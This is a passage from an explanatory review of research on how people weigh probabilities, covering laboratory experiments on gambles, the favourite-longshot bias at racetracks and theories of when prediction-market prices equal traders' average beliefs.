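According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that these students weighed what they had seen correctly but had seen too little. In that case the reversal would come from a false belief about the odds and would not be evidence about decision weights. Barron and Ursino reported that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and its size depended heavily on the kind of problem, but some of it remained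 when they removed almost all of the sampling error. The average of 36 points in the original study is therefore a poor guide to how differently people weigh a probability once they have experienced it.

Traders on an exchange get both a description of the odds and feedback, since they see a price that reads like a stated probability and then learn the outcome. Feedback can quickly outweigh the description. In repeated choices between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people at first tend to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they prefer the gamble. Someone who regularly sells longshots faces a similar gamble, with a small profit most of the time and a rare large loss. Experience could make such traders more willing to sell, which would push the price of longshots down, possibly below what the bets are worth.

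### Weights as a sign of uncertainty

A newer explanation is that people find gambles hard to value and settle for something in the middle. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested this by asking people how sure they were of their decisions. In the main experiment on gambles, 500 people recruited online each valued at least six gambles, which offered between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%. After each answer, they stated how certain they were that the gamble was worth that much to them, give or take 50 cents. Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty as the shortfall from full certainty, and people were less than fully certain of 83% of their answers.

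The more uncertain people said they were, the less attention they seemed to pay to the odds. If they valued gambles in proportion to the probability of winning, each extra percentage point of probability would add one point to their valuation as a share of the prize. In the regression, it added 0.73 points when people reported no uncertainty and only about 0.40 when they reported 50% uncertainty. On the fitted line, as uncertainty rises from zero to 50%, the average valuation of a 5% chance rises from 23% of the prize to 34%, and that of a 95% chance falls from 89% to 70%. These valuations are only a rough illustration, because a straight line probably fits poorly at the ends.

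Among people who reported no doubt, the median valuation matched the probabilities almost exactly. The regression slope in the same group was only 0.73, partly because regression follows averages, which are sensitive to extreme answers. People can overvalue a 5% chance by much more than they can undervalue it, so careless answers raise the average valuation. At 95%, careless answers lower the average because there is more room to undervalue the chance.

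In Enke and Graeber's model, each valuation is a compromise between what the gamble is really worth to the person and a default answer in the middle, which they estimated at about 40% of the prize. The more doubt people have, the closer their valuation is to the default. This resembles the random-error explanation for misjudged frequencies, and Enke and Graeber found a similar effect on beliefs. When 500 other people used coloured balls to work out which of two bags a computer had drawn from, the slope relating their answers to the correct probabilities fell by 21 points as uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%. If this explanation is right, people misjudge and misweigh probabilities partly for the same reason.

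A correlation with doubt doesn't prove that difficulty causes the distortion, because careless people might both give poor valuations and report more doubt. Enke and Graeber therefore made some of the gambles harder to read, for example by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. This raised reported uncertainty by 45% and moved valuations further towards the middle. If the distortion came only from a fixed taste for small chances, valuations would not have moved, since the gambles were the same. The experiment shows that difficulty can add to the distortion, but not that it accounts for all the distortion in an ordinary gamble.

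### The dispute over gambles without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) had participants value both ordinary gambles and "mirrors", which looked like gambles but paid their average value for certain. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays exactly $2.50, so valuing it correctly takes arithmetic but no judgement about risk. Yet people overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued those of likely ones, often as strongly as they did with real gambles. Those who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show the strongest distortions with gambles. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something made up of several parts.

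Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his result to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of participants made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions, and that the similarity between mirrors and gambles came from these participants. This group also often valued an option below one that was plainly worse, 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for real gambles. According to Simonsohn's blog, Data Colada, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated that pattern.

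In a longer response, Oprea objected that the critics' results depended on medians and were "knife edge", so that a small change in the data would overturn them. He also thought medians poorly represented people's overall tendencies. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the use of medians. An example shows why the choice between medians and averages matters. Suppose 70 of 100 people correctly value the $2.50 mirror, and the other 30 pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The median is about $2.50, but the average is $5.50. For a mirror worth $22.50, the same behaviour gives an average of $19.50. The averages look like probability weighting, although 70 people made no error and the other 30 were only guessing.

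The critics see such guesses as a fault of the experiment that hides people's real attitudes to risk, while Oprea thinks they may be a cruder version of what people do when they face an ordinary gamble. People who made larger errors with mirrors also showed stronger distortions with gambles, which fits his view, but general carelessness would produce that correlation too. *Oprea's Reply to Data Colada* added that he had not rejected prospect theory, which describes how people choose and has always been ambiguous about why. Other critics accept his findings but dispute the inference. They argue that if people show an irrational pattern even without risk, that supports prospect theory's description of their choices under risk.

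There is good evidence that difficulty makes the distortion worse, since Enke and Graeber also found this in experiments with different tasks. The claim that difficulty explains nearly all of the distortion is much weaker, because the participants who best understood Oprea's instructions valued mirrors and gambles differently.

### Stakes, practice and trading

If decision weights are a matter of taste, higher stakes should make little difference. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payoff, and they were only slightly more risk seeking when the stakes were smaller. That valuation may be somewhat exaggerated, because the students stated selling prices, which tend to be higher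 than cash equivalents inferred from choices.

The result counts against the view that people don't bother to think, but less against Enke and Graeber's account. A large prize helps only if extra effort makes the gamble easier to value, and someone who doesn't know how to value a 5% chance of a month's income may remain unsure however long they think. On their account, clearer presentation should help more than higher stakes. Practice should also help if it teaches people a reliable way to compare a price with a probability.

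According to research on learning from experience, repeated exposure should weaken the overweighting of rare events and may reverse it, particularly for traders who have seen only a few outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that practice would help, arguing that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weight probabilities properly.

Trading could improve prices even if nobody learns anything. Enke (2022) suggested that people who doubt their own decisions may avoid betting aggressively in markets, which would filter out some of their errors. He, Graeber and Oprea have tested this idea in experimental markets. It works only if the people who make the largest errors also doubt their decisions. Someone who likes long odds and knows exactly how poor the odds are has no such reason to hold back. If decision weights are tastes of this kind, these buyers will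 keep buying longshots for as long as they have money, and the price will fall to the true probability only if other traders will sell them as many contracts as they want.

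## Racetrack records and the rival explanations of overpriced longshots

Racetrack bettors stake their own money without being told the probabilities, so the odds reflect both what they believe the probabilities are and how they weigh them. The records cover millions of horses and show overpriced longshots in almost every country studied, but economists still disagree about the cause. Thaler and Ziemba (1988), in *Anomalies*, argued that betting is in one respect a better test of rational pricing than the stock market, because a bet has a definite value as soon as the race is over, while the value of a share today depends partly on what someone will pay for it tomorrow.

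### Early studies

The first known evidence of the bias comes from Griffith's *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), which used results from up to 1,386 races run in 1947. Griffith multiplied the number of winners at given odds by the total return on a winning $1 bet, then compared the product with the number of horses that ran at those odds. At 4/1, for example, a winning $1 bet returns $5, including the stake. If 100 horses run at 4/1 and bettors are right on average, 20 should win, leaving aside the track's cut, and 20 × 5 equals the number of horses. A higher product means that the horses won more often than the betting implied.

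Griffith found that the product was too high for favourites and too low for longshots, with the crossover at a probability of about 16%. He then repeated the work on races from August 1934, when he assumed bettors had far less money, and found a crossover of 18%. He thought the odds were good on the whole, but left open whether the discrepancy was an error in judging the odds or a preference for certain odds. Much of the later research has tried to settle that question.

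Economists at first favoured bettors' preferences as the explanation for overpriced longshots. Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, describe how Martin Weitzman analysed 12,000 New York races in 1965 as if one average bettor, whom he called Mr. Avmart, had been willing to back a horse at any odds. This required Mr. Avmart to love risk, accepting a lower average return for a chance of a large win. Ali (1977), in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors*, found the same pattern of odds in 20,247 harness races, and his estimates also implied a taste for risk.

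Thaler and Ziemba suggested that bettors may enjoy betting on longshots more than on favourites, partly for the bragging rights when one wins. Jullien and Salanié found this appealing but thought it explained too much. Nobody has measured the enjoyment separately, so a researcher can assume whatever amount makes the theory fit the data.

### The record for American races from 1992 to 2001

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, assembled a dataset about ten times larger than any before it, covering all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. They kept 5.6 million after dropping races with complications such as dead heats. Betting on every horse at 100/1 or longer would have lost about 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for picking horses at random and 5.5% for backing the favourite in every race. Random betting loses more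 than the track's cut because it stakes as much on longshots as on favourites, while most people's money goes on favourites.

The curve looked similar in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, although bookmakers set the odds in Britain. Bets on extreme favourites did not make money in any of these datasets, contrary to what Thaler and Ziemba had suggested. The last race of the day did not differ significantly from the others in the much larger record, whereas several small studies had reported that bettors neglect favourites even more in that race, when most of them are trying to win back their losses.

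The track's cut explains why such a large bias offered no profit to anyone following a simple rule. Suppose the track keeps 17% of the pool, and a longshot with a 1% chance of winning attracts 2% of the money. Its backers get back 0.83 × 1/2, or 41.5 cents per dollar on average. A bettor who instead backs all the rivals, in proportion to the money already on them, gets back 0.83 × 99/98, or about 84 cents. Avoiding the longshot reduces the loss from 58.5% to about 16%, but does not eliminate it. More elaborate methods can be profitable, and Ziemba (2023), in *Pari-mutuel betting markets*, describes professional syndicates that operate like hedge funds.

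### Why bets to win cannot identify the cause

If horses at 100/1 return 39 cents on the dollar, they win about once in 259 races, because a winning $1 ticket pays $101. Two explanations could account for why people back them. Bettors may know that the chance is 1 in 259 but want a $100 win badly enough to bet anyway. Or they may care only about average profit but treat the chance as 1 in 101, which makes the bet look fair.

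Snowberg and Wolfers express the two theories as conditions that must hold at every level of odds:

Love of risk: p × U(O) = 1

Misperceived probability: π(p) × (O + 1) = 1

Here p is the true chance of winning, O is the profit on a winning $1 bet, U(O) is the value of that win compared with keeping the dollar, and π(p) is the probability the bettor acts on. For the 100/1 horse, either U(100) is 259 or π(1/259) is 1/101. At each level of odds, each theory has one quantity to adjust and one frequency to match, so both fit any record of winning bets perfectly, and more races would not help to choose between them.

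"Misperceived" is also a loose term. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that π may describe a preference for some kinds of gamble instead of a mistaken belief, so their test can't separate decision weights from beliefs.

One theory about beliefs, which Robert Henery proposed in 1985, is that bettors dismiss some of their losses as bad luck. He estimated that they ignore about 2.5% of their losses. A horse that loses 99% of its races would then seem to lose 96.5%, which raises its apparent chance of winning from 1% to 3.5%. For a horse with an even chance, the apparent chance rises only from 50% to 51.3%. Jullien and Salanié found that this simple rule did not fully fit their British data.

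The distortion needed to explain racetrack odds is much smaller than the one in choice experiments. When Green, Lee and Rothschild fitted Prelec's function to American races from 2016 to 2018, a 1% chance received a weight of 1.9%, compared with 5.5% on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Love of risk, however, would have to be strong enough for the average bettor to find a 50% chance of $123 as attractive as $100 for certain.

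### A test with bets on the first two or three horses

Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets to distinguish between the theories. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order, a quinella pays if they finish first and second in either order, and a trifecta requires the first three in order. Love of risk and misperceived probability explain the prices of bets to win equally well, but they predict different prices for these combinations.

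In a race with one horse at 4/1 and another at 9/1, the odds correspond to chances of 20% and 10%, leaving aside the track's cut. Bets to win return about −18% at all odds between 4/1 and 9/1, so the misperception theory implies that bettors judge both horses equally well. If the 4/1 horse wins, the remaining horses share the other 80% of the original chances, and the 9/1 horse's chance of coming second is 10/80, or 12.5%. An exacta with the 4/1 horse first and the 9/1 horse second therefore has a chance of 20% × 12.5%, or 2.5%, and should pay 39/1. The reverse order has a chance of 10% × 20/90, or 2.2%, and should pay about 44/1. Snowberg and Wolfers found the same average odds for such pairs.

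A bettor who loves risk would see the exacta differently, as a single longshot bet at 39/1, even though neither horse is much of a longshot. Bets to win show how much return people give up at such odds. If love of risk explains those low returns, an exacta at 39/1 should win only about once in 54 times, or 1.8% of the time. The actual figure was much closer to 2.5%.

The quinella on the same horses paid about 20/1, which in the love-of-risk model implies a 4.6% chance that they take the first two places. Dividing 1.8% by 4.6% gives the 4/1 horse only about a 40% chance of having beaten the 9/1 horse, but it actually did so about 60% of the time. When the 9/1 horse wins, the model uses that horse's exacta, at 44/1, and underestimates it instead, giving the 4/1 horse a 65% chance. The model therefore tends to give the losing horse the higher chance. Over 60,288 pairs of first and second finishers,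 its predictions were negatively correlated with the results, while the misperception model's were positively correlated.

Snowberg and Wolfers also compared predicted prices with actual ones for each kind of bet. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Error, love of risk | Error, misperceived probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% |
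| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% |

The calculation of the chance of coming second assumes that the remaining horses keep their relative chances once the winner is excluded. When frequencies from the data replaced this assumption, the misperception model's error fell to 24.4% for exactas and 49.0% for trifectas, while the love-of-risk model's was 33.7% and 98.0%. The misperception model is clearly more accurate, but it still predicts the prices of individual bets poorly. The records also give payoffs only for combinations that won, so nobody can check the prices of the many that lost.

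### Whether bettors judge a combination in stages

The result also depends on bettors judging a compound bet one stage at a time. In the example, they judge the chance that the 4/1 horse wins, then the chance that the other comes second, which is about the same as a 7/1 horse's chance of winning. Neither chance is small, so misperception hardly affects the price. Bettors who judged the exacta as a single 2.5% chance would misjudge it as much as they do a horse at 39/1.

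If people treat an exacta as one long shot, the misperception model predicts exactly the same prices as love of risk, because both carry over the overpricing of a 39/1 horse to the exacta. The test therefore rejects any theory in which people treat a compound bet this way, including a theory of misperception. The theory that passes combines misperceived probabilities with judgement in stages. Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory evidence that people often fail to reduce compound gambles to a single probability, which makes this combination plausible, but they have no direct evidence of how people at the track think about an exacta.

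Jullien and Salanié reached a rather different conclusion using data on 34,443 British flat races run between 1986 and 1995. They estimated separately how bettors weigh the chance of winning and the chance of losing the stake. The weights on winning were almost the same as the probabilities, but bettors gave too much weight to losing, particularly when the chance of losing was around 20%. If so, the bias comes mainly from a dislike of favourites that might lose, and bettors don't exaggerate the chances of longshots. Because Jullien and Salanié used only bets to win, they had to assume a particular form for how bettors value money, and a different form might have changed the weights.

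### Disagreement and random bets

Many other theories don't assume that the typical bettor loves risk or misjudges probabilities. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) reviewed seven explanations in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* and noted that they predict much the same relation between odds and returns, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Ali offered an explanation based on disagreement among bettors. In a race between two horses, if bettors' opinions vary and the median opinion is correct, the odds are less extreme than that opinion because each person has only a limited amount to bet. Amit Gandhi and Ricardo Serrano-Padial developed a model with two groups of bettors, one that knows the true chances and one whose beliefs are random. Green, Lee and Rothschild report in *The Favorite-Longshot Midas* (2018) that this model reproduces the bias in bets to win, using three numbers fitted to the data.

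A little uninformed money can be enough to overprice a longshot. Suppose a tenth of the pool in a ten-horse race comes from people who pick horses at random. They put about 1% of the pool on each horse, including one with a 0.4% chance of winning. That horse's share of the pool is then at least two and a half times its chance of winning, even if every informed bettor avoids it. The track's cut again makes it unprofitable to correct the error by backing the other horses.

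This explanation assumes less about people's psychology than the others, since it allows most bettors to be perfectly rational. But it doesn't explain the random beliefs. Snowberg and Wolfers argue that their test also counts against theories of disagreement and limited arbitrage, if bettors judge a combination bet by its overall chance of winning.

### Private information

The odds may also be wrong because well-informed people bet without knowing what the others know. In *Late Informed Betting and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that bettors with private information wait until the last minute to avoid revealing it. They then bet at the same time, and nobody can react to the final odds.

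Suppose ten people each have a tip about a race between two evenly matched horses, and each tip is independently right 60% of the time. Everyone bets $10 on the horse their tip favours, and seven choose horse A, which gives it 70% of the pool. Someone who saw all ten bets would put A's chance at about 84%, because A has four more tips than its rival and each extra tip multiplies A's odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A bet on the rival therefore costs 30 cents per dollar of payout, although the rival has only a 16% chance of winning.

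If the tips were right only 52% of the time, the same bets would justify giving the favourite only a 58% chance, and the favourite would be overpriced. As Nash (2018) notes in *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities*, the theory therefore predicts that the bias disappears or reverses when private information is poor. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* states that the theory also depends on bettors not knowing the final odds. If they could see the odds and then change their bets, they would move money from the longshot to the favourite until the error was gone.

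Even one well-informed person may leave favourites underpriced. Ottaviani and Sørensen give the example of a pool with $50 on each of two horses and a bettor who knows that one has a 75% chance of winning. If the track takes no cut, the bettor makes the most money by betting $36.60. That raises the horse's share of the pool to only 63%, because every further dollar would reduce the payout on the dollars already bet.

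Hyun Song Shin argued in the early 1990s that, in markets where bookmakers set the odds, they shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves against insiders. An insider who puts £10 on a certain winner costs the bookmaker £500 at 50/1 but only £10 at even odds. Whelan (2025), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, tested this argument in a model where ordinary bettors are right on average. A small share of insiders barely changed the odds on longshots relative to favourites, but a somewhat larger share forced bookmakers to cut all their odds so far that ordinary bettors stopped betting and the market collapsed.

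The favourite–longshot bias may well have different causes in different markets. Shin's theory cannot explain the American record, since no bookmaker sets the odds in a parimutuel pool. Explanations that depend on how a pool works likewise do not apply to bookmakers who compete on fixed odds. For those markets, Whelan (2024) shows in *Risk aversion and favourite–longshot bias in a competitive fixed-odds betting market* that disagreement among bettors can produce a realistic bias if the bookmakers dislike risk.

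### Misleading odds from the racetrack

North American tracks publish predicted odds for every horse on the morning of a race. These "morning lines" don't affect payouts, but Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, argue that the lines mislead inexperienced bettors. They collected the predictions for 238,297 starts at 30 tracks between 2016 and 2018. Morning odds of 30/1 implied a chance of about 3%, but only 1.1% of the horses given those odds won (83 of 7,869). Horses at 1/1 had an implied chance of about 40% and won 56% of the time.

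The bias in the final odds varied greatly between tracks, and some had none. People who bet at random lost more at tracks where the morning odds were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.63 between inaccuracy and average return. These differences are hard to explain with any theory based on human nature, because there is no obvious reason why people in West Virginia should misjudge small probabilities or love risk when people in Indiana do not.

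In the model that Green and colleagues propose, inexperienced bettors believe the morning odds and bet first. Professionals know how often horses with such odds actually win, and bet just before the race. Tracks give them a rebate on every dollar they stake, so it is worthwhile for them to correct some of the error. For one race at Charles Town in West Virginia, the morning odds implied a 41% chance for the favourite, but its estimated chance was 55%. If everyone had followed the morning odds, a $1 bet on the favourite would have returned $1.11 on average, and a $1 bet on either of two horses at 20/1 only 41 cents. In the model, professionals back the favourite until its return falls to 89 cents, when a rebate of 11 cents lets them break even. The two longshots then return 54 cents each, more than before but still much less than the favourite.

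The betting in 6,500 races followed this sequence. Half an hour before the start, the odds were on average close to the morning predictions, and then money moved towards the favourite, fastest near the end. Late betting by people with private information would produce a similar pattern. The model's predictions of returns on bets to win were off by an average of 3.8 cents per dollar, compared with 7.0 cents for probability weighting and 9.2 cents for love of risk. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because that model uses the record of winners at each track, while each rival had one parameter for all the tracks.

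A correlation across 30 tracks could also have other causes. Track oddsmakers say they try to predict how the public will bet. If the public at some track overbets longshots for another reason, an honest prediction will contain the same bias. This explanation is incomplete, because the morning odds are even more compressed than the final odds, and a good prediction would not be. Green and colleagues call the predictions deceptive and estimate that they increase some tracks' income by as much as 25%. The extra income gives tracks a motive, but it does not show that anyone misleads bettors on purpose, because an oddsmaker who is merely reluctant to post extreme odds would cause the same error.

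Their theory, like that of Snowberg and Wolfers, attributes the bias to bettors who act on the wrong probabilities, but the two differ over where those probabilities come from. Publishing better predictions should remove most of the bias if bettors get the wrong probabilities from the track, but not if the errors come from a general human tendency.

### Hong Kong, Japan and newer tests

In 1988, Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall found no favourite-longshot bias in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and Busche confirmed the result six years later with another 2,690 races there and 1,738 in Japan. A later study reported the same for New Zealand. Griffith found the bias in a smaller sample than any of those from Hong Kong or Japan, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain its absence there.

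These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the idea that all horse bettors overweight small chances and that prices must show it. Green and colleagues point out that tracks in all three places publish ratings for the horses instead of predicted odds, which fits their explanation. However, the countries may also differ in how much professionals bet and who goes to the races, and comparing a few countries can't separate these influences.

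Newer studies have mostly supported some form of misperception. In 2019, Pierre-André Chiappori and three colleagues, including Gandhi and Salanié, concluded that a model that lets bettors' preferences differ still needs probability weighting to match the data. Matti Koivuranta and Marko Korhonen, also in 2019, attributed the bias in Finnish and Swedish harness racing to misperception. As far as Green and colleagues know, no track outside North America publishes morning odds for parimutuel races. If they are right, the Finnish and Swedish bias must have a source other than morning odds.

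## Theory of when a price equals the traders' average belief

In several of the racetrack theories, longshots are overpriced even though bettors are right on average. The same can happen on an exchange for binary contracts, depending mainly on how much money traders stake when they disagree with the price. By 2004 researchers routinely read prices as "market probabilities", and they supported this with Friedrich Hayek's general argument that prices pool scattered information. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, complained that they had not derived this reading from the behaviour of traders. When he tried to derive it, he found that the price need not equal the mean belief, the average of the probabilities that traders give the event.

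### Manski's model

Manski's traders disagree about the chance of an event. They are risk neutral, and each has a fixed budget that is too small to move the price. A risk-neutral trader who thinks "yes" is even slightly too cheap puts the whole budget into it, and one who thinks it slightly too dear puts the whole budget into "no". At a price of p, a budget of y buys y/p "yes" contracts or y/(1 − p) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no". If F(p) is the share of traders whose beliefs are below p, and rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, then

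(1 − F(p)) / p = F(p) / (1 − p)

which simplifies to

p = 1 − F(p)

So the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies.

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and their beliefs range evenly from 0% to 20%. The mean belief is 10%, but the price is 16.7 cents. About 17 traders have beliefs above 16.7%, and they spend $1,667 on 10,000 "yes" contracts. The other 83 spend $8,333 on 10,000 "no" contracts at 83.3 cents each. If the true chance is also 10%, the "yes" buyers lose an average of 40% of their money. The price is above the mean belief because betting against a longshot costs more than betting on it. Here a "no" costs five times as much as a "yes", so it takes five "no" buyers to match one "yes" buyer.

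An observer who sees only the price can infer still less, because many sets of beliefs lead to the same price. At a price of p, the mean belief is lowest if the traders with beliefs above the price are barely above it and the rest think the event impossible, which gives an average of p × p. It is highest if the traders with beliefs above the price are certain of the event and the rest are barely below the price, which gives p × 1 + (1 − p) × p. The mean belief can therefore lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². Manski applied this to a contract that cost 75 cents in October 2002 and would pay out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. The traders' mean belief could have been anything from 56% to 94%.

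Manski noted that the range of mean beliefs compatible with a given price narrows near 0 and 1, and concluded that extreme prices are very informative about mean beliefs. This is true in percentage points, but the range can still be wide relative to the price, which matters more to someone deciding whether a longshot is overpriced. For example, an 8-cent price is compatible with mean beliefs from 0.6% to 15.4%.

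Letting traders learn from the price doesn't necessarily correct it. A trader who starts with an estimate of 5%, sees a price of 16.7 cents and raises the estimate to 12% still thinks the contract is overpriced and still puts everything into "no". As long as traders move their estimates only part of the way towards the price, the price doesn't change.

The same equation appears in Ali's work on racetrack pools, for a race with two horses and no cut for the track. Manski presented the model as a simple baseline and warned that the results were fragile. If budgets and beliefs are related, the price depends on traders' beliefs weighted by their budgets rather than counted equally. If traders dislike risk, the price depends on how much they dislike it. He suggested that researchers who want to know what people believe might do better to ask them and pay them for accuracy.

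### The reply of Wolfers and Zitzewitz

Few people would bet everything they have on a price that seems half a cent wrong. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, therefore let traders choose how much to stake. In their basic model traders have log utility, which means that they value wealth by its logarithm. Doubling their money adds the same amount of satisfaction whether they start with $100 or $100,000, and losing all of it is unbearable. A trader with wealth y and belief q chooses the number of contracts, x, that maximises

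q × ln(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × ln(y − xp)

The first logarithm is of the trader's wealth if the event happens, when each contract brings a profit of 1 − p, and the second is of the wealth if it does not. At the best choice of x, one more contract would add as much satisfaction in the first case as it would cost in the second, after weighting each by its probability:

q(1 − p) / (y + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (y − xp)

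Solving for x gives

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means buying "no". A trader who agrees with the price buys nothing, and a trader who disagrees with it by twice as much buys twice as many contracts. Purchases of "yes" and "no" must balance, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. Because p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, y(q − p) must also add up to zero, which happens only when

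p = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y)

This is the mean belief weighted by wealth. If wealth and beliefs are unrelated, it is simply the mean belief.

If a sceptic puts the chance at 5%, an optimist puts it at 15%, and each has $1,000, the price is 10 cents. The optimist buys about 556 "yes" contracts for $56, and the sceptic buys 556 "no" contracts for $500. If the optimist has $3,000 instead, the price is (1,000 × 5 + 3,000 × 15) / 4,000, or 12.5 cents. If the sceptic has $3,000 instead, it is 7.5 cents. Weighting by wealth improves the forecast if the richer traders are the better judges. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested that accurate traders may become richer in the long run, but the formula gives inherited money the same weight as money earned by trading.

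Log utility also removes the bias in the example of the 100 traders. At 10 cents, half of them want to buy and half want to sell, and the buyers want to buy as many contracts as the sellers want to sell. Manski's price was higher because a trader who put the probability at 16% staked as much against the contract as one who thought the event impossible.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also sketch a market in which everyone holds the same belief and trades for excitement. Traders who want that excitement at the lowest cost buy whichever side is cheaper, which keeps the price at the shared belief. If one side attracts extra money, such as bets from Boston Red Sox fans, the price stays there only if enough of these cost-conscious traders take the other side.

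### More and less cautious traders

Gjerstad (2004), working at the same time, proved the same result for log utility in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* and examined other attitudes to risk. Economists often measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person, 1 for log utility and higher for more cautious people. The table shows the price the sceptic and the optimist would settle on if they had equal wealth and the same coefficient.

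| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Price when beliefs are 5% and 15% |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 15.0¢ |
| 0.5 | 11.1¢ |
| 1 (log utility) | 10.0¢ |
| 5 | 9.0¢ |

Traders with a coefficient below 1 bet aggressively, but the sceptic must put up about 90 cents for each contract and runs short of money first, so the price rises above the mean belief. Very cautious traders bet small amounts, roughly in proportion to the gap in log-odds between their belief and the price. In log-odds, 5% is further from 10% than 15% is, so the sceptic has more influence and the price falls below the mean.

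Gjerstad proved that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, a risk-aversion coefficient between 0.5 and 1 puts the price closer to 50% than the mean belief, and a coefficient above 1 puts it further away. If the mean belief is accurate, risk-averse traders can therefore produce the favourite-longshot bias without systematically misjudging probabilities. With coefficients of 0.68 to 0.97, taken from a well-known set of estimates, and beliefs clustered around the middle of their range, the calculated price was within 0.8 cents of the mean belief. These calculations covered only mean beliefs from 30% to 70%, so they provide little evidence about longshots.

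Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich showed in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) that when traders share the same attitude to risk, only log utility makes the price equal their mean belief in general. Other utility functions can still do so in special cases, for example when beliefs are symmetric around 50%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz used simulations to test how much this matters. They spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and calculated the price for risk-aversion coefficients from 0 to 20. The price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief, except with risk-neutral traders. Widening the range to 20 points widened the gaps, but they remained small for ordinary levels of risk aversion, because most traders whose beliefs are within 10 or 20 points of the price bet roughly in proportion to the difference, much as they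 would with log utility. Other shapes of belief distribution gave similar results.

The gaps between price and average belief were very small at prices from 20 to 80 cents and largest near $0 and $1. Part of the gap at those extremes arose because the simulations replaced impossible beliefs, such as −2%, with 0%, which skewed the distribution. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that prices close to $0 or $1 may be less useful as forecasts, particularly when traders disagree widely, trading is restricted or traders have an unusual appetite for risk.

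### Comparing prices with what people believed

On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on TradeSports, and in polls about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which beliefs would fit both numbers under 21 combinations of attitudes to risk and shapes for the distribution of beliefs. The implied mean belief was between 54% and 59% in every case. This was close to the price, but theory predicts small errors in a close race anyway.

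Wolfers and Zitzewitz got a direct record of beliefs from Probability Football, a free internet contest. For each National Football League game in the 2000 to 2003 seasons, players stated the probability that a given team would win. A player scored 100 − 400(w − q)² points per game, where q was the stated probability and w was 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost, so honest answers earned the most points on average. Players gave about 1,320 answers per game and 1.4 million in all. Only the top three players won money, which might tempt people to gamble on extreme answers, and about 40% of players did answer 0% or 100% for at least a tenth of their games. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped these players, who rarely ranked near the top.

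Prices on the real-money market were generally close to the mean of the remaining answers. Where they differed, the price was further from 50% than the mean, as the model predicts for risk-averse traders. A risk-aversion coefficient of 5 fitted best, far above the 0 implied by Manski's assumption of risk neutrality.

The comparison assumes that contestants in a free game held the same beliefs as people who traded for money. If the traders knew more about injuries and team form, their prices would be more extreme than the contestants' average even under log utility. Averaging many uncertain answers also pulls the result towards the middle. The figure of 5 may therefore reflect a difference in knowledge more than caution.

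Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used the University of Michigan's survey of American consumers, which asked how likely a $1,000 investment in a broad share fund was to grow by at least 10% in a year. The answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or 2 best reconciled them with the prices of share options. Wolfers and Zitzewitz did not consider either exercise a robust way to measure risk aversion, but both are evidence against the assumption that traders are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets. They regard Manski's model as the worst case, not a typical one.

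### Underreaction to news

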